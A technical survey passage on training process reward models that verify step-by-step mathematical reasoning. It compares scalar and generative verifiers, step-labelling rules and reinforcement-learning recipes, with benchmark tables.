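*VersaPRM* tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the PRM's scores weighted a vote among 16 of them. The table gives the accuracy of self-consistency in per cent, and how many points each PRM added.

| Subject | Self-consistency | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
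| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Weighted voting is also an easy test for a PRM, since one that gave every solution the same score would still match self-consistency. The mathematics PRMs did not beat self-consistency in any group of subjects outside mathematics when used for best-of-N, which relies on the scores alone.

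VersaPRM, the team's own scalar PRM, does much better. The team started with a Llama-based PRM trained on human-labelled mathematics and trained it further on 84,098 solutions to questions from all 14 subjects, with labels from a larger Llama model. VersaPRM beat the mathematics PRMs in every subject. The team highlights law, where VersaPRM gained 7.9% over self-consistency and Qwen's PRM gained 1.3% (the table gives Qwen's PRM only 0.35 points). VersaPRM made these gains even though the team estimates that only about 75% of the solutions had correct labels.

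To test whether VersaPRM had merely learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions, the team trained one version on only the mathematics questions and another on a random mixture of the same size. The version trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the Llama version.

A PRM with a value head can therefore learn to judge arguments about law or biology. But VersaPRM was trained and tested on the same subjects, so its results don't show that a scalar PRM can judge a subject it has never seen. Khalifa and colleagues test this more directly, using physics and code.

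### The same value head with other training data

Zhang and colleagues also trained a scalar PRM on Math-Shepherd's 440,000 solutions and their Monte Carlo labels. It has the same base model and kind of value head as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but it averages 28.9 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averages 73.5. The difference in training data alone accounts for the gap of about 45 points. The 7-billion-parameter generative PRM of Zhao and colleagues averages 75.2 with one verdict per step, less than 2 points above the better scalar model.

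Label quality probably doesn't account for all 45 points, because the two scalar models were trained on different solutions. When Zhang's team filtered their set of 860,000 solutions, the resulting PRM did only about as well as a PRM trained on a judging model's labels, which had an average score of 46.5. The rest of the increase to 73.5 may have come from more data. In a larger experiment, the team filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. Other papers give different numbers of training examples for the released model. Zhao and colleagues list about 344,000, while *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.5 million.

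The source of the labels does seem to determine how steeply scores fall as problems get harder. All the models in this table are scalar PRMs that Zhang and colleagues built on the same base model:

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
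| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Training on the larger Monte Carlo set gives the best score on GSM8K and one of the worst on Omni-MATH. The models trained on Monte Carlo labels score 54 or 55 points lower on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest, while the other two score 24 or 25 points lower. The human labels cover only MATH problems but transfer best to Olympiad problems.

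Written reasoning isn't necessary to keep the decline small either. Zhao and colleagues trained a direct generative PRM on 23,000 filtered examples, and its score falls only from 63.9 on GSM8K to 55.9 on Omni-MATH.

### How a wrong step earns a good label

Monte Carlo labels depend only on final answers. Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and the problem asks for the probability of drawing a red one. A solution begins:

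1. The probability is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4.

Step 2 is invalid, but 16/64 does happen to equal 1/4. Eight continuations from here would very likely all reach 1/4, so the soft and hard labels would both be 1, and sampling a thousand continuations would not correct them.

A wrong step can also get a good label when a continuation repairs the mistake. For a hard label based on eight continuations, each of which succeeds with probability p independently of the others,

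P(label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

With p = 0.1 this is 57%, so a wrong step from which one continuation in ten recovers will usually be labelled "correct". A correct step in a problem so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds has the same p, and so a 43% chance of being labelled "incorrect". The label cannot distinguish the two cases. This matters little on easy problems, where nearly every continuation from a correct step succeeds, but a great deal on Olympiad problems, which probably explains the steep falls in the table. A stricter rule doesn't help, because it also rejects more correct steps. When Zhang's team required more of the eight continuations to succeed, results got worse on both ProcessBench and best-of-8.

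ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that, like the marble one, reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On average across the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, the one trained on human labels in 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 53.9%.

### Repairing the labels

One remedy is to judge a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Zhao and colleagues divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A correct step in a hard problem might lower the rate from 0.10 to 0.09, a ratio of 0.9, and be accepted. A mistake that lowers it from 0.75 to 0.10 is rejected, even though some continuations still succeed. Compared with ordinary hard labels, labels based on this ratio raised their generative PRM's average on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

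Xie and colleagues repaired the labels of a scalar PRM in two stages. First, a judging model checked whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. Continuations that did so counted as failures for that step. (This would miss the marble error, which no continuation corrects.) Second, they trained a PRM on the new labels and used it to score its own training steps. Where the score differed from the label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score, then trained again.

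They applied this to 128,000 solutions without changing the base model or the kind of output. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after both stages. This is the clearest evidence that noisy labels, rather than the value head, cause much of the poor performance.

The repair has limits, though. In a test against human labels, the first stage raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The second stage could reinforce the PRM's own mistakes. The final PRM still scores 77.9 on GSM8K but only 42.8 on Omni-MATH. In best-of-8 selection it reached 75.9%, about the same as self-consistency at 75.8%.

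*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* builds the possibility of recovery into the scalar model itself. For each step the model estimates a, the probability that the step breaks a valid solution, and b, the probability that it repairs a faulty one. The probability p that the solution is valid then changes according to

p(new) = p(old) · (1 − a) + (1 − p(old)) · b

If the apple solution's false subtraction has lowered p to 0.10 and the next step corrects it, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.80, p rises to about 0.82. A right final answer no longer implies that every earlier step was right, so the model can learn from plentiful answer labels alongside a small set of human step labels. In beam search, the model improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6%.

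Step labels from formal tools avoid sampling noise. FOVER, a method by Kamoi and colleagues, uses Z3 and Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. According to Rahman and Alsharari's *VeriBound* (2026), PRMs trained on this symbolic material also became better at checking ordinary mathematics and general reasoning. If this result is robust, accurate labels from a narrow field may be more useful than noisy ones from the target field. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and still beats a prompted judging model on ProcessBench, by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

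Making a scalar PRM stricter does not always improve its overall score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to accept fewer wrong steps. On the MATH problems, the retrained model located the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of correct ones, down from 91.1%. Its F1 barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0.

### The best scores in late 2026

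Generative verifiers have the highest ProcessBench scores in these comparisons. The most recent comparison is in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026), whose generative PRM judges each step in the context of the whole solution, including later steps. It leaves out the filtered Qwen PRMs, so the table below adds scores from Zhao and colleagues.

| Verifier | Kind | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
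| o1-mini, prompted | Generative | 87.9 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight votes | Generative | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scalar | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B, one verdict | Generative | 77.6 |
| GPRM-14B | Generative | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B, one verdict | Generative | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scalar | 73.5 |

The true record is probably higher, because o1-mini dates from 2024 and neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026. Among the trained PRMs, the largest scalar model still outscores every generative model that gives a single verdict, but it is more than twice the size of any of them. GPRM-14B's one clear advantage is that it scores about the same on Omni-MATH (75.3) as on GSM8K (74.7).

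These scores alone are not enough to credit that advantage to written reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. GPRM-14B receives later steps as input, while an ordinary scalar PRM does not. The GenPRM models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had already been trained to reason at length, while the Qwen PRMs started from mathematics models without that training. The training problems, labels and number of examples also differ. To isolate the effect of the output form, researchers have to train both kinds of PRM from the same base model on the same labelled solutions.

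## Training a verifier to write out its checks

A scalar PRM can learn from step labels alone. A generative PRM also needs written checks to imitate, and the usual label sets contain none. PRM800K, for example, records whether a step is right but not why. Researchers therefore have a language model write checks, keep those whose verdicts agree with labels they trust, and train the new verifier to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it uses the same loss as pretraining:

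loss = − Σⱼ log P(vⱼ given x and v₁ … vⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the problem and its solution, and v₁, v₂, … are the tokens of the check, including its verdicts. A check may have a thousand tokens but only a few verdicts, so most of the loss comes from the reasoning. But only the verdicts can be compared with the labels, so a check with bad reasoning can pass if its verdicts happen to be correct. The recipes differ mainly in how they try to prevent this.

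### Checks of whole solutions

GenRM, the 2024 verifier of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, judges a whole solution at once. For GSM8K, they trained it as follows:

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro writes 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems. The team keeps up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem.
2. The same model grades each solution step by step. Its prompt includes a reference solution, which can be any model-written solution that reaches the right answer.
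3. The team keeps a check if its final "Yes" or "No" agrees with an automatic answer checker. If no more than half of the checks of a solution agree with the answer checker, the team drops them all.
4. A smaller Gemma model learns to write the remaining checks without seeing the reference solution. It also practises writing correct solutions, and its total loss is (loss on checks) + λ · (loss on solutions), with λ = 1/4.

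The reference solution is included because the filter is weak, since a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" passes half the time, whatever it wrote beforehand. Gemini finds the real mistake more often when it has a correct solution to compare against, and verifiers trained on these checks were significantly better. Training on several checks per solution also helped, probably because different checks contain different errors. Training the verifier to write solutions as well improved verification on every task, but too much of this training made verification worse.

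The filter does not test whether a check judges individual steps correctly. In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find what share of her working time a songwriter spends editing. The solution correctly adds up her hours as 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. GenRM correctly rejects the solution, but it also marks the addition as wrong and gives the same sum as the correction. This mistake is harmless if only the final verdict counts, but a PRM has to judge each step correctly, so it needs step labels.

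### Labels from changes in the success rate

Zhao and colleagues label the steps for GenPRM by sampling continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* did, but they take more samples and use a different rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes up to 2,048 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, and the team drops any problem whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. Every solution begins with "Step 1:", which leads the model to number its steps. Splitting the text at line breaks instead can break up a single step.

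A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then finishes the solution many times from each step. It writes 128 continuations per step if fewer than 10% of solutions to the problem succeed, 32 if at least 90% do, and 64 otherwise. Hard problems need more continuations because successes are rare. If continuations from a correct step succeed 2% of the time, eight continuations will all fail about 85% of the time, but 128 will all fail only about 8% of the time.

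The team uses these success rates to label each step with its ratio rule, which it calls relative progress estimation. A step passes if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. If half of all attempts at a problem succeed, and the rate falls to 0.45 after the first step of a solution and to 0.20 after the second, the first step passes (0.45/0.50 = 0.90) and the second fails (0.20/0.45 ≈ 0.44).

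| | Success rate | Ratio | Label if the ratio must be 0.8 | Label if any success counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | | |
| After step 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Correct | Correct |
| After step 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | Wrong | Correct |

The older rule counts step 2 as correct because one continuation in five still reaches the answer. The ratio is less useful after the first error. If step 3 carries the mistake forward and the rate stays at 0.20, the step's ratio is 1.00 and it counts as correct. The ratio rule can also miss a gradual decline, since five steps with ratios of 0.85 would all pass while lowering the rate from 0.50 to 0.22.

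The team trained the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM with several versions of the rule. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench.

| A step is correct if | One verdict | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| any continuation succeeds | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| the ratio is at least 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| the ratio is at least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| the ratio is at least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| the ratio is at least 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

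Subtracting one rate from the other, instead of dividing, gave between 74.1 and 74.3 with one verdict.

A correct step shouldn't lower the chance of success, but a threshold of 1.0 would still reject many correct steps because the measured rates are noisy. Suppose a correct step leaves the true rate at 0.5, and each measurement uses 64 continuations. The measured ratio will fall below 1.0 nearly half the time by chance, but below 0.8 only about one time in ten.

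The 0.8 threshold has a modest benefit, which appears in an unexpected place. With one verdict, it raised F1 from 72.9 to 78.7 on GSM8K, the easiest set, but lowered it from 73.2 to 72.2 on OlympiadBench. The team also compared the thresholds on the benchmark it used for its main results, so some of the best threshold's lead may be due to chance. However, the next stage of the recipe removes many bad labels whichever rule produced them, so the comparison probably understates the difference between the rules.

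### Checks that run code

QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, writes the checks for GenPRM. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests whatever code can check. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and QwQ then continues. If the output contradicts the analysis, QwQ usually rechecks its reasoning until the two agree. At the end, QwQ gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

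Finally, consensus filtering keeps a solution only if QwQ's verdicts and the labels from the success rates agree on every step. This removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 examples.

The finished verifier also writes and runs code. In one example, a solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2°. GenPRM's analysis first accepts this because it treats 86° as 90° − 2°. It then runs a program, which shows that the two values differ. The verifier first attributes the difference to a possible rounding error, but a second program also finds the values unequal, and the verifier calculates cos 86° as about 0.070 and sin 2° as about 0.035. It then corrects the subtraction to 90 − 86 = 4, concludes that the step should have used sin 4°, and rejects it.

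This case is not typical, because the written reasoning does most of the work. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of the checks and tested them with eight votes:

| Trained on | At test time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writes code but does not run it | 64.2 |
| Code | Writes and runs code | 69.6 |
| Reasoning | Writes reasoning | 78.8 |
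| Both | Writes reasoning only | 79.3 |
| Both | Writes both but does not run the code | 79.9 |
| Both | Writes both and runs the code | 80.5 |

Adding code to a verifier that already reasons in text improves it by 1.7 points, and only 0.6 of those points come from running the code. A program can confirm that 48 − 18 is not 32, but it is less useful for judging whether a solution is based on a misreading of the problem or uses the wrong theorem.

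*SCI-PRM* (2026) uses code execution to label steps in scientific solutions that call tools. If the code in a step crashes or times out, the step automatically gets a negative label. Code that runs can still calculate the wrong thing, so a second stage samples continuations, and a language model judges whether the solution chose a suitable tool, gave it the right inputs and used its output properly.

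### Why untrained reasoning models judge badly

Reasoning models already write long, careful arguments, but when asked for a verdict they often don't give one that a program can read. Khalifa and colleagues found this when they tested four such models before building ThinkPRM, their own generative PRM. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, a readable verdict was missing from 7.9% of checks by QwQ-32B-Preview, 13.3% by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and 51.4% by the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

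Some models gave their verdict in the wrong format. Others started solving the problem instead of checking the solution, probably because their training had rewarded solving. Others repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. One problem asked for the value of

1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

The 14-billion-parameter model found a mistake in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It then solved the problem itself, though it could have stopped there. It correctly got √2, but its numerical check gave 2.414, the value of the first denominator rather than the whole expression. It got stuck in a loop, returning to the two numbers again and again.

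A readable verdict could also contradict the reasoning before it. When the same model checked a geometry solution, it raised doubts about three of the steps and then accepted the solution "with some reservations".

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Changing a few words could move F1 by 3 or 4 points. QwQ-32B-Preview had an F1 of 65.4 on OlympiadBench when asked for the number of the first wrong step before its overall verdict, and 50.6 when asked only for "yes" or "no". But the longer answer format also raised the share of unreadable verdicts from 7.9% to 18.3%.

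### A thousand filtered checks

ThinkPRM's training data come from PRM800K. QwQ-32B-Preview writes four checks of each solution, with a verdict on every step. The team keeps a check if it meets three conditions:

1. Every step has a readable verdict.
2. Every verdict matches the human label.
3. The check is no longer than 4,096 tokens.

The length limit removes rambling checks. Requiring every verdict to match tends to remove long solutions, because each extra step is another chance for a mismatch.

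The team stopped at 1,000 checks, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. They contain 8,099 step labels, of which only 625 mark a step as wrong, and average 1,037 tokens. Training on them took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.5 hours for QwQ-32B-Preview. This table shows the effect on OlympiadBench:

| Model | F1 before | Unreadable before | F1 after | Unreadable after |
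|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

The models only had to decide whether a solution was right, not find its first error, so these scores are not comparable with the usual ProcessBench results. Random guessing scores 39.1 on this task.

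Much of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain may come from learning to finish its checks. If its unreadable checks had been as accurate as its readable ones, it would have scored about 84 without any training. That assumption is generous, because the unreadable checks were probably on harder solutions. Training changed the smallest model more. Even with the same correction, it would have scored only about 10 before training, far below guessing, so its readable verdicts must have been nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no". QwQ-32B-Preview improved even though it produced more unreadable checks after training. The team trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation, and thinks full training would fix this problem.

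The trained ThinkPRM judges all the steps in one continuous text, and once it has called a step wrong, it is more likely to reject the steps that follow. Its scores also cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor guide to how uncertain the verdict is.

### Filtering by steps or by the final answer

PRM800K's human labels are expensive, so Khalifa and colleagues tested whether they could filter the training checks using only the correctness of each solution's final answer. They trained two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For one, they kept a check only if all its step verdicts matched the human labels, which gave 65,000 checks. For the other, they kept a check if its verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer, which gave 128,000. In guided beam search on 100 MATH problems, the model trained on the larger set did substantially worse.

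The looser filter can train the verifier on the worse of two checks, as the marble problem shows. It keeps a check that accepts the cancelled 6s in 16/64, because the solution still ends in the right answer, and discards one that rejects the cancellation and everything after it.

More data did help when the filter used step labels. Models trained on all 65,000 checks selected better solutions to MATH problems than models trained on 1,000, but did somewhat worse on tasks outside mathematics. Training on more checks seems to have made the verifiers more specialised.

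### Learning from rejected checks

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes use of the checks that a filter would throw away, which contain useful information about what bad checking looks like. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes four analyses of each PRM800K example. Its prompt tells it to review the earlier steps, explain the current one, trace where its data come from, and check its consistency and calculations. Each analysis ends with a "Yes" or "No" on the current step. The roughly 289,000 analyses that match the human label serve as examples for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

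Reviewing earlier steps can reveal omissions that the current step alone does not show. One problem defines an emirp as a number whose digits form a prime when reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution mentions that 19 is prime but never reverses it. In the step being scored, it correctly finds that 32 is not prime and answers 23. R-PRM detected the omission and gave the step a score of 0.05.

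The rejected analyses come in at a second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers pair an accepted analysis w with a rejected analysis l of the same step. If P is a text's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ its probability under a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (P(w) / P₀(w)) − log (P(l) / P₀(l)) ] )

The loss falls as the model, compared with its frozen copy, makes the accepted analysis more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on about 269,000 pairs, with no new labels, raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 65.2 to 70.4 with ten votes per step.

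The second stage also made the verifier stricter. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 55.5% of flawed solutions, up from 40.1%, but accepted only 65.6% of correct ones, down from 75.5%. F1 rose because the two percentages moved closer together and their average increased. In best-of-N, a verifier that rejects a third of correct solutions can still work well if it gives flawed ones even lower scores.

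### Labels without people or known answers

Unlike these recipes, which all depend on human labels or an answer key, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses neither. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step becomes its label. For each solution, *ScalePRM* then randomly selects one check that agrees with the majority on every step as the training example. This gives about 63,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

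| How the team chose the training checks | F1, verdicts only | F1, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the known answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Taking a majority vote of several checks on each step worked better than showing the checker the right answer. According to Rahman and colleagues, the answer distracts the checker, which tends to approve faulty steps if the solution ends correctly and to reject sound ones if it doesn't. A reference solution did help GenRM, but GenRM's labels concern the final answer, so focusing on the answer does little harm there. Its checker also saw a full solution. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of steps, while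 a single check agreed on 76%.

The results in the right-hand column complicate the case for written reasoning. Models that gave only a verdict for each step did better on ProcessBench than models that also wrote out their reasons, whichever training checks the team used. But the reasoning verifier was more effective for training a generator. The generator trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the one trained with the verdict-only verifier.

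Labels can also come from planting errors. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a chain of symbolic reasoning that a program has verified. They insert an error at a chosen step, recompute everything after it, and confirm that the altered step does not follow from the earlier ones. In the apple problem, this would mean changing 48 − 18 = 30 to 48 − 18 = 32 and recomputing the last step as 32 ÷ 2 = 16. They then translate the result into ordinary language. Because they planted the error, the location of the first error is certain, and because they recomputed the later steps, those steps look natural. PRMs trained on this data got better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems, but Chi and Wang call the transfer to mathematics preliminary. Planted errors may also differ from those language models make on their own.

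### What the label counts leave out

Generative PRMs have a reputation for needing very little data, but the reported figures, though accurate, measure different things and leave out most of the work involved. Khalifa and colleagues stress that ThinkPRM uses 1% of PRM800K's labels, and Zhao and colleagues stress that GenPRM needs only 23,000 examples.

| Recipe | Model that wrote the checks | Models trained | Training examples |
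|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 23,000 solutions |
| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Distill, 1.5 to 14 billion; QwQ-32B-Preview | 1,000 solutions |
| R-PRM | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 289,000 single steps, 269,000 pairs |
| ScalePRM | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63,000 solutions |

GenPRM's 23,000 examples are whole solutions of about eight steps each, so they contain roughly 180,000 step labels, compared with ThinkPRM's 8,099. If those examples are what remained after a 51% cut, the team had labelled about 47,000 solutions. At 64 continuations per step, that would take on the order of 20 million continuations. ScalePRM needs about a million checks to produce its 63,000 examples.

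ThinkPRM's rejected checks took much less compute to generate. If the team sampled four checks for each of PRM800K's 98,000 solutions to get its larger set of 65,000 accepted checks, about one in six passed. At that rate, 1,000 accepted checks would have taken about 6,000 attempts.

ThinkPRM gets more from each label because the label comes with text. The 1,000 checks contain about a million tokens of QwQ's reasoning, or 128 tokens per label, while a scalar PRM learns only "right" or "wrong". The models were also already capable before this training. GenPRM still scores 71.7 on ProcessBench with a quarter of its data, while R-PRM scores 52.6 with 12,800 examples and 65.2 with the full set. The recipes differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that GenPRM started from models that could already reason at length and R-PRM did not.

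A stronger teacher helps but is not essential. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues say that GenRM doesn't need one, because Gemini wrote both the solutions and the checks, but the Gemma models trained on those checks were less capable than Gemini. ScalePRM provides a cleaner test. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the checks for training another copy of itself, voting on each step gave an F1 of 65.1, compared with 67.5 when the larger Qwen3-32B wrote them. QwQ-32B-Preview also improved by training on its own checks, after the bad ones were filtered out using human labels. In both cases the new information came from the filter, since the model could already write good checks, but not reliably.

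The cost of producing written checks still limits how many a team can use. *VRPRM* (2025), a PRM for problems that include images, criticises GenPRM's recipe for this cost. VRPRM instead uses a small set of written checks to teach the model to reason about steps, then trains it with reinforcement learning on 40,000 examples that have labels but no written reasoning.

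## Training verifiers with reinforcement learning

A verifier trained by supervised fine-tuning can imitate its teacher's written checks closely and still often judge wrongly, because the verdict is only a small part of each check. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own checks and is rewarded for each one that reaches the right verdict.

*RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a verifier together, argues that reinforcement learning should help verifiers generalise, because generators generalise better when they learn by trial and error than when they copy worked solutions. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reason, which is that the training loss soon stopped falling when they fine-tuned a verifier on a large fixed set of filtered checks.

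### From verdicts to rewards

Most of these verifiers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The verifier writes several checks of the same step or solution.
2. A check earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The advantage of a check is its reward minus the average reward of the group.
4. An update makes every token of a check more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

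With G checks and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of check i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/G) · Σⱼ rⱼ

Suppose the verifier checks the step "48 − 18 = 32" four times. The label is "wrong", and the average reward is 0.75.

| Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 − 18 is 30 | Wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
| 32 + 18 is 50, which is not 48 | Wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
| The 18 apples should be added | Wrong | 1 | +0.25 |
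| The subtraction is fine | Correct | 0 | −0.75 |

The third check receives the same reward as the first two, even though the reason it gives is nonsense. Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would roughly double them in this example.

If all four verdicts agree, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that step. This happens often with yes-or-no verdicts. A verifier that is right 90% of the time on each independent check will give four identical verdicts about 66% of the time. Xiong's team found that their verifier's verdicts quickly became uniform and that progress stopped after about 200 updates. GRPO limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. They raised the upper limit from the usual 20% to 28%, which helps unlikely tokens become more probable.

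A verifier can also earn high rewards by always giving the more common verdict. Under one of Xiong's labelling rules, 70.2% of the steps counted as correct, so the team discarded steps until the two labels were equally common. In *RL Tango*, the generator was mostly wrong at first, and the verifier soon learned to call everything incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions.

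### A reward for every step

StepWiser, the verifier that Xiong and colleagues built at Meta, judges one step at a time. The team first taught the generator to divide its solutions into coherent chunks of reasoning, instead of splitting them at blank lines. This reduced the average number of steps per solution from 9.9 to 6.8 for their 7-billion-parameter model.

The labels come from sampled continuations, 16 from each chunk. The team tried three rules for turning success rates into labels. One accepts a chunk if any continuation succeeds, and another uses the ratio of the success rates after and before the chunk, as GenPRM does. The third combines the success rate with a measure of progress. If q is the success rate after the chunk and p the rate before it, the chunk counts as correct when

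q + α · [ (1 − p)⁴ − (1 − q)⁴ ] > 0

The term in brackets is the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. With α = 0.8, the value used for the 7-billion-parameter model, a fall in the success rate from 0.45 to 0.20 gives a score of about −0.05, so the chunk counts as wrong. A fall from 0.50 to 0.45 gives about 0.43, and the chunk passes. Labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning took another five days.

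The team trained several versions on labels from the ratio rule to measure what reinforcement learning and written reasoning each contribute. The versions that give only a verdict are direct generative PRMs, though the paper calls them discriminative. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Output | Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
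| Reasoning, then verdict | Supervised | 23.1 | – |
| Verdict only | Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | Reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning adds 10 to 12 points even when the verifier writes no reasoning. Written reasoning adds only 2 more points to the smaller model's score but almost 13 to the larger one's, presumably because the larger model reasons better to begin with. The larger model's score falls to 47.9 if the reasoning is removed, and to the same level if the reasoning is kept but the labels are left unbalanced.

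Supervised training on written checks did not improve the small model here, although it worked well for ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM's checks had to match human labels, and its base models could already reason at length.

With the third labelling rule, the 7-billion-parameter StepWiser scores 61.9 at finding errors, compared with 39.7 for the supervised verdict-only model. This is still well below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scalar PRM with filtered labels and a base model specialised in mathematics. StepWiser's lead over the verdict-only model is much smaller when the verifier guides a generator, which rewrites any chunk the verifier rejects, up to five times. In that test, average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2% with StepWiser and to 61.5% with the verdict-only model.

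### A reward for the final verdict only

The verifier in *RL Tango* is trained without step labels. It writes a judgement of every step, but its reward depends only on its verdict on the whole solution. It averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench. StepWiser scored higher, which Xiong and colleagues took as strong evidence that a verifier learns much more with step labels.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results from the same kind of reward. Their method, TIPS, has a model write its reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on this prediction. Checking the steps should help the model predict well, so rewarding good predictions should also reinforce good checking. In one of their examples, a solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on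 the grounds that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The verifier detects that the solution has swapped the base and the exponent, so it predicts that the answer is wrong.

The researchers support the idea with a bound from information theory. Let R be what the model has computed from reading the solution, Z its written reasoning, Y the true step labels and D whether the final answer is right. If the model's final prediction is wrong with probability P, then

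I(Z; Y given R) ≥ H(D given R) − H(P) − H(D given Y and R)

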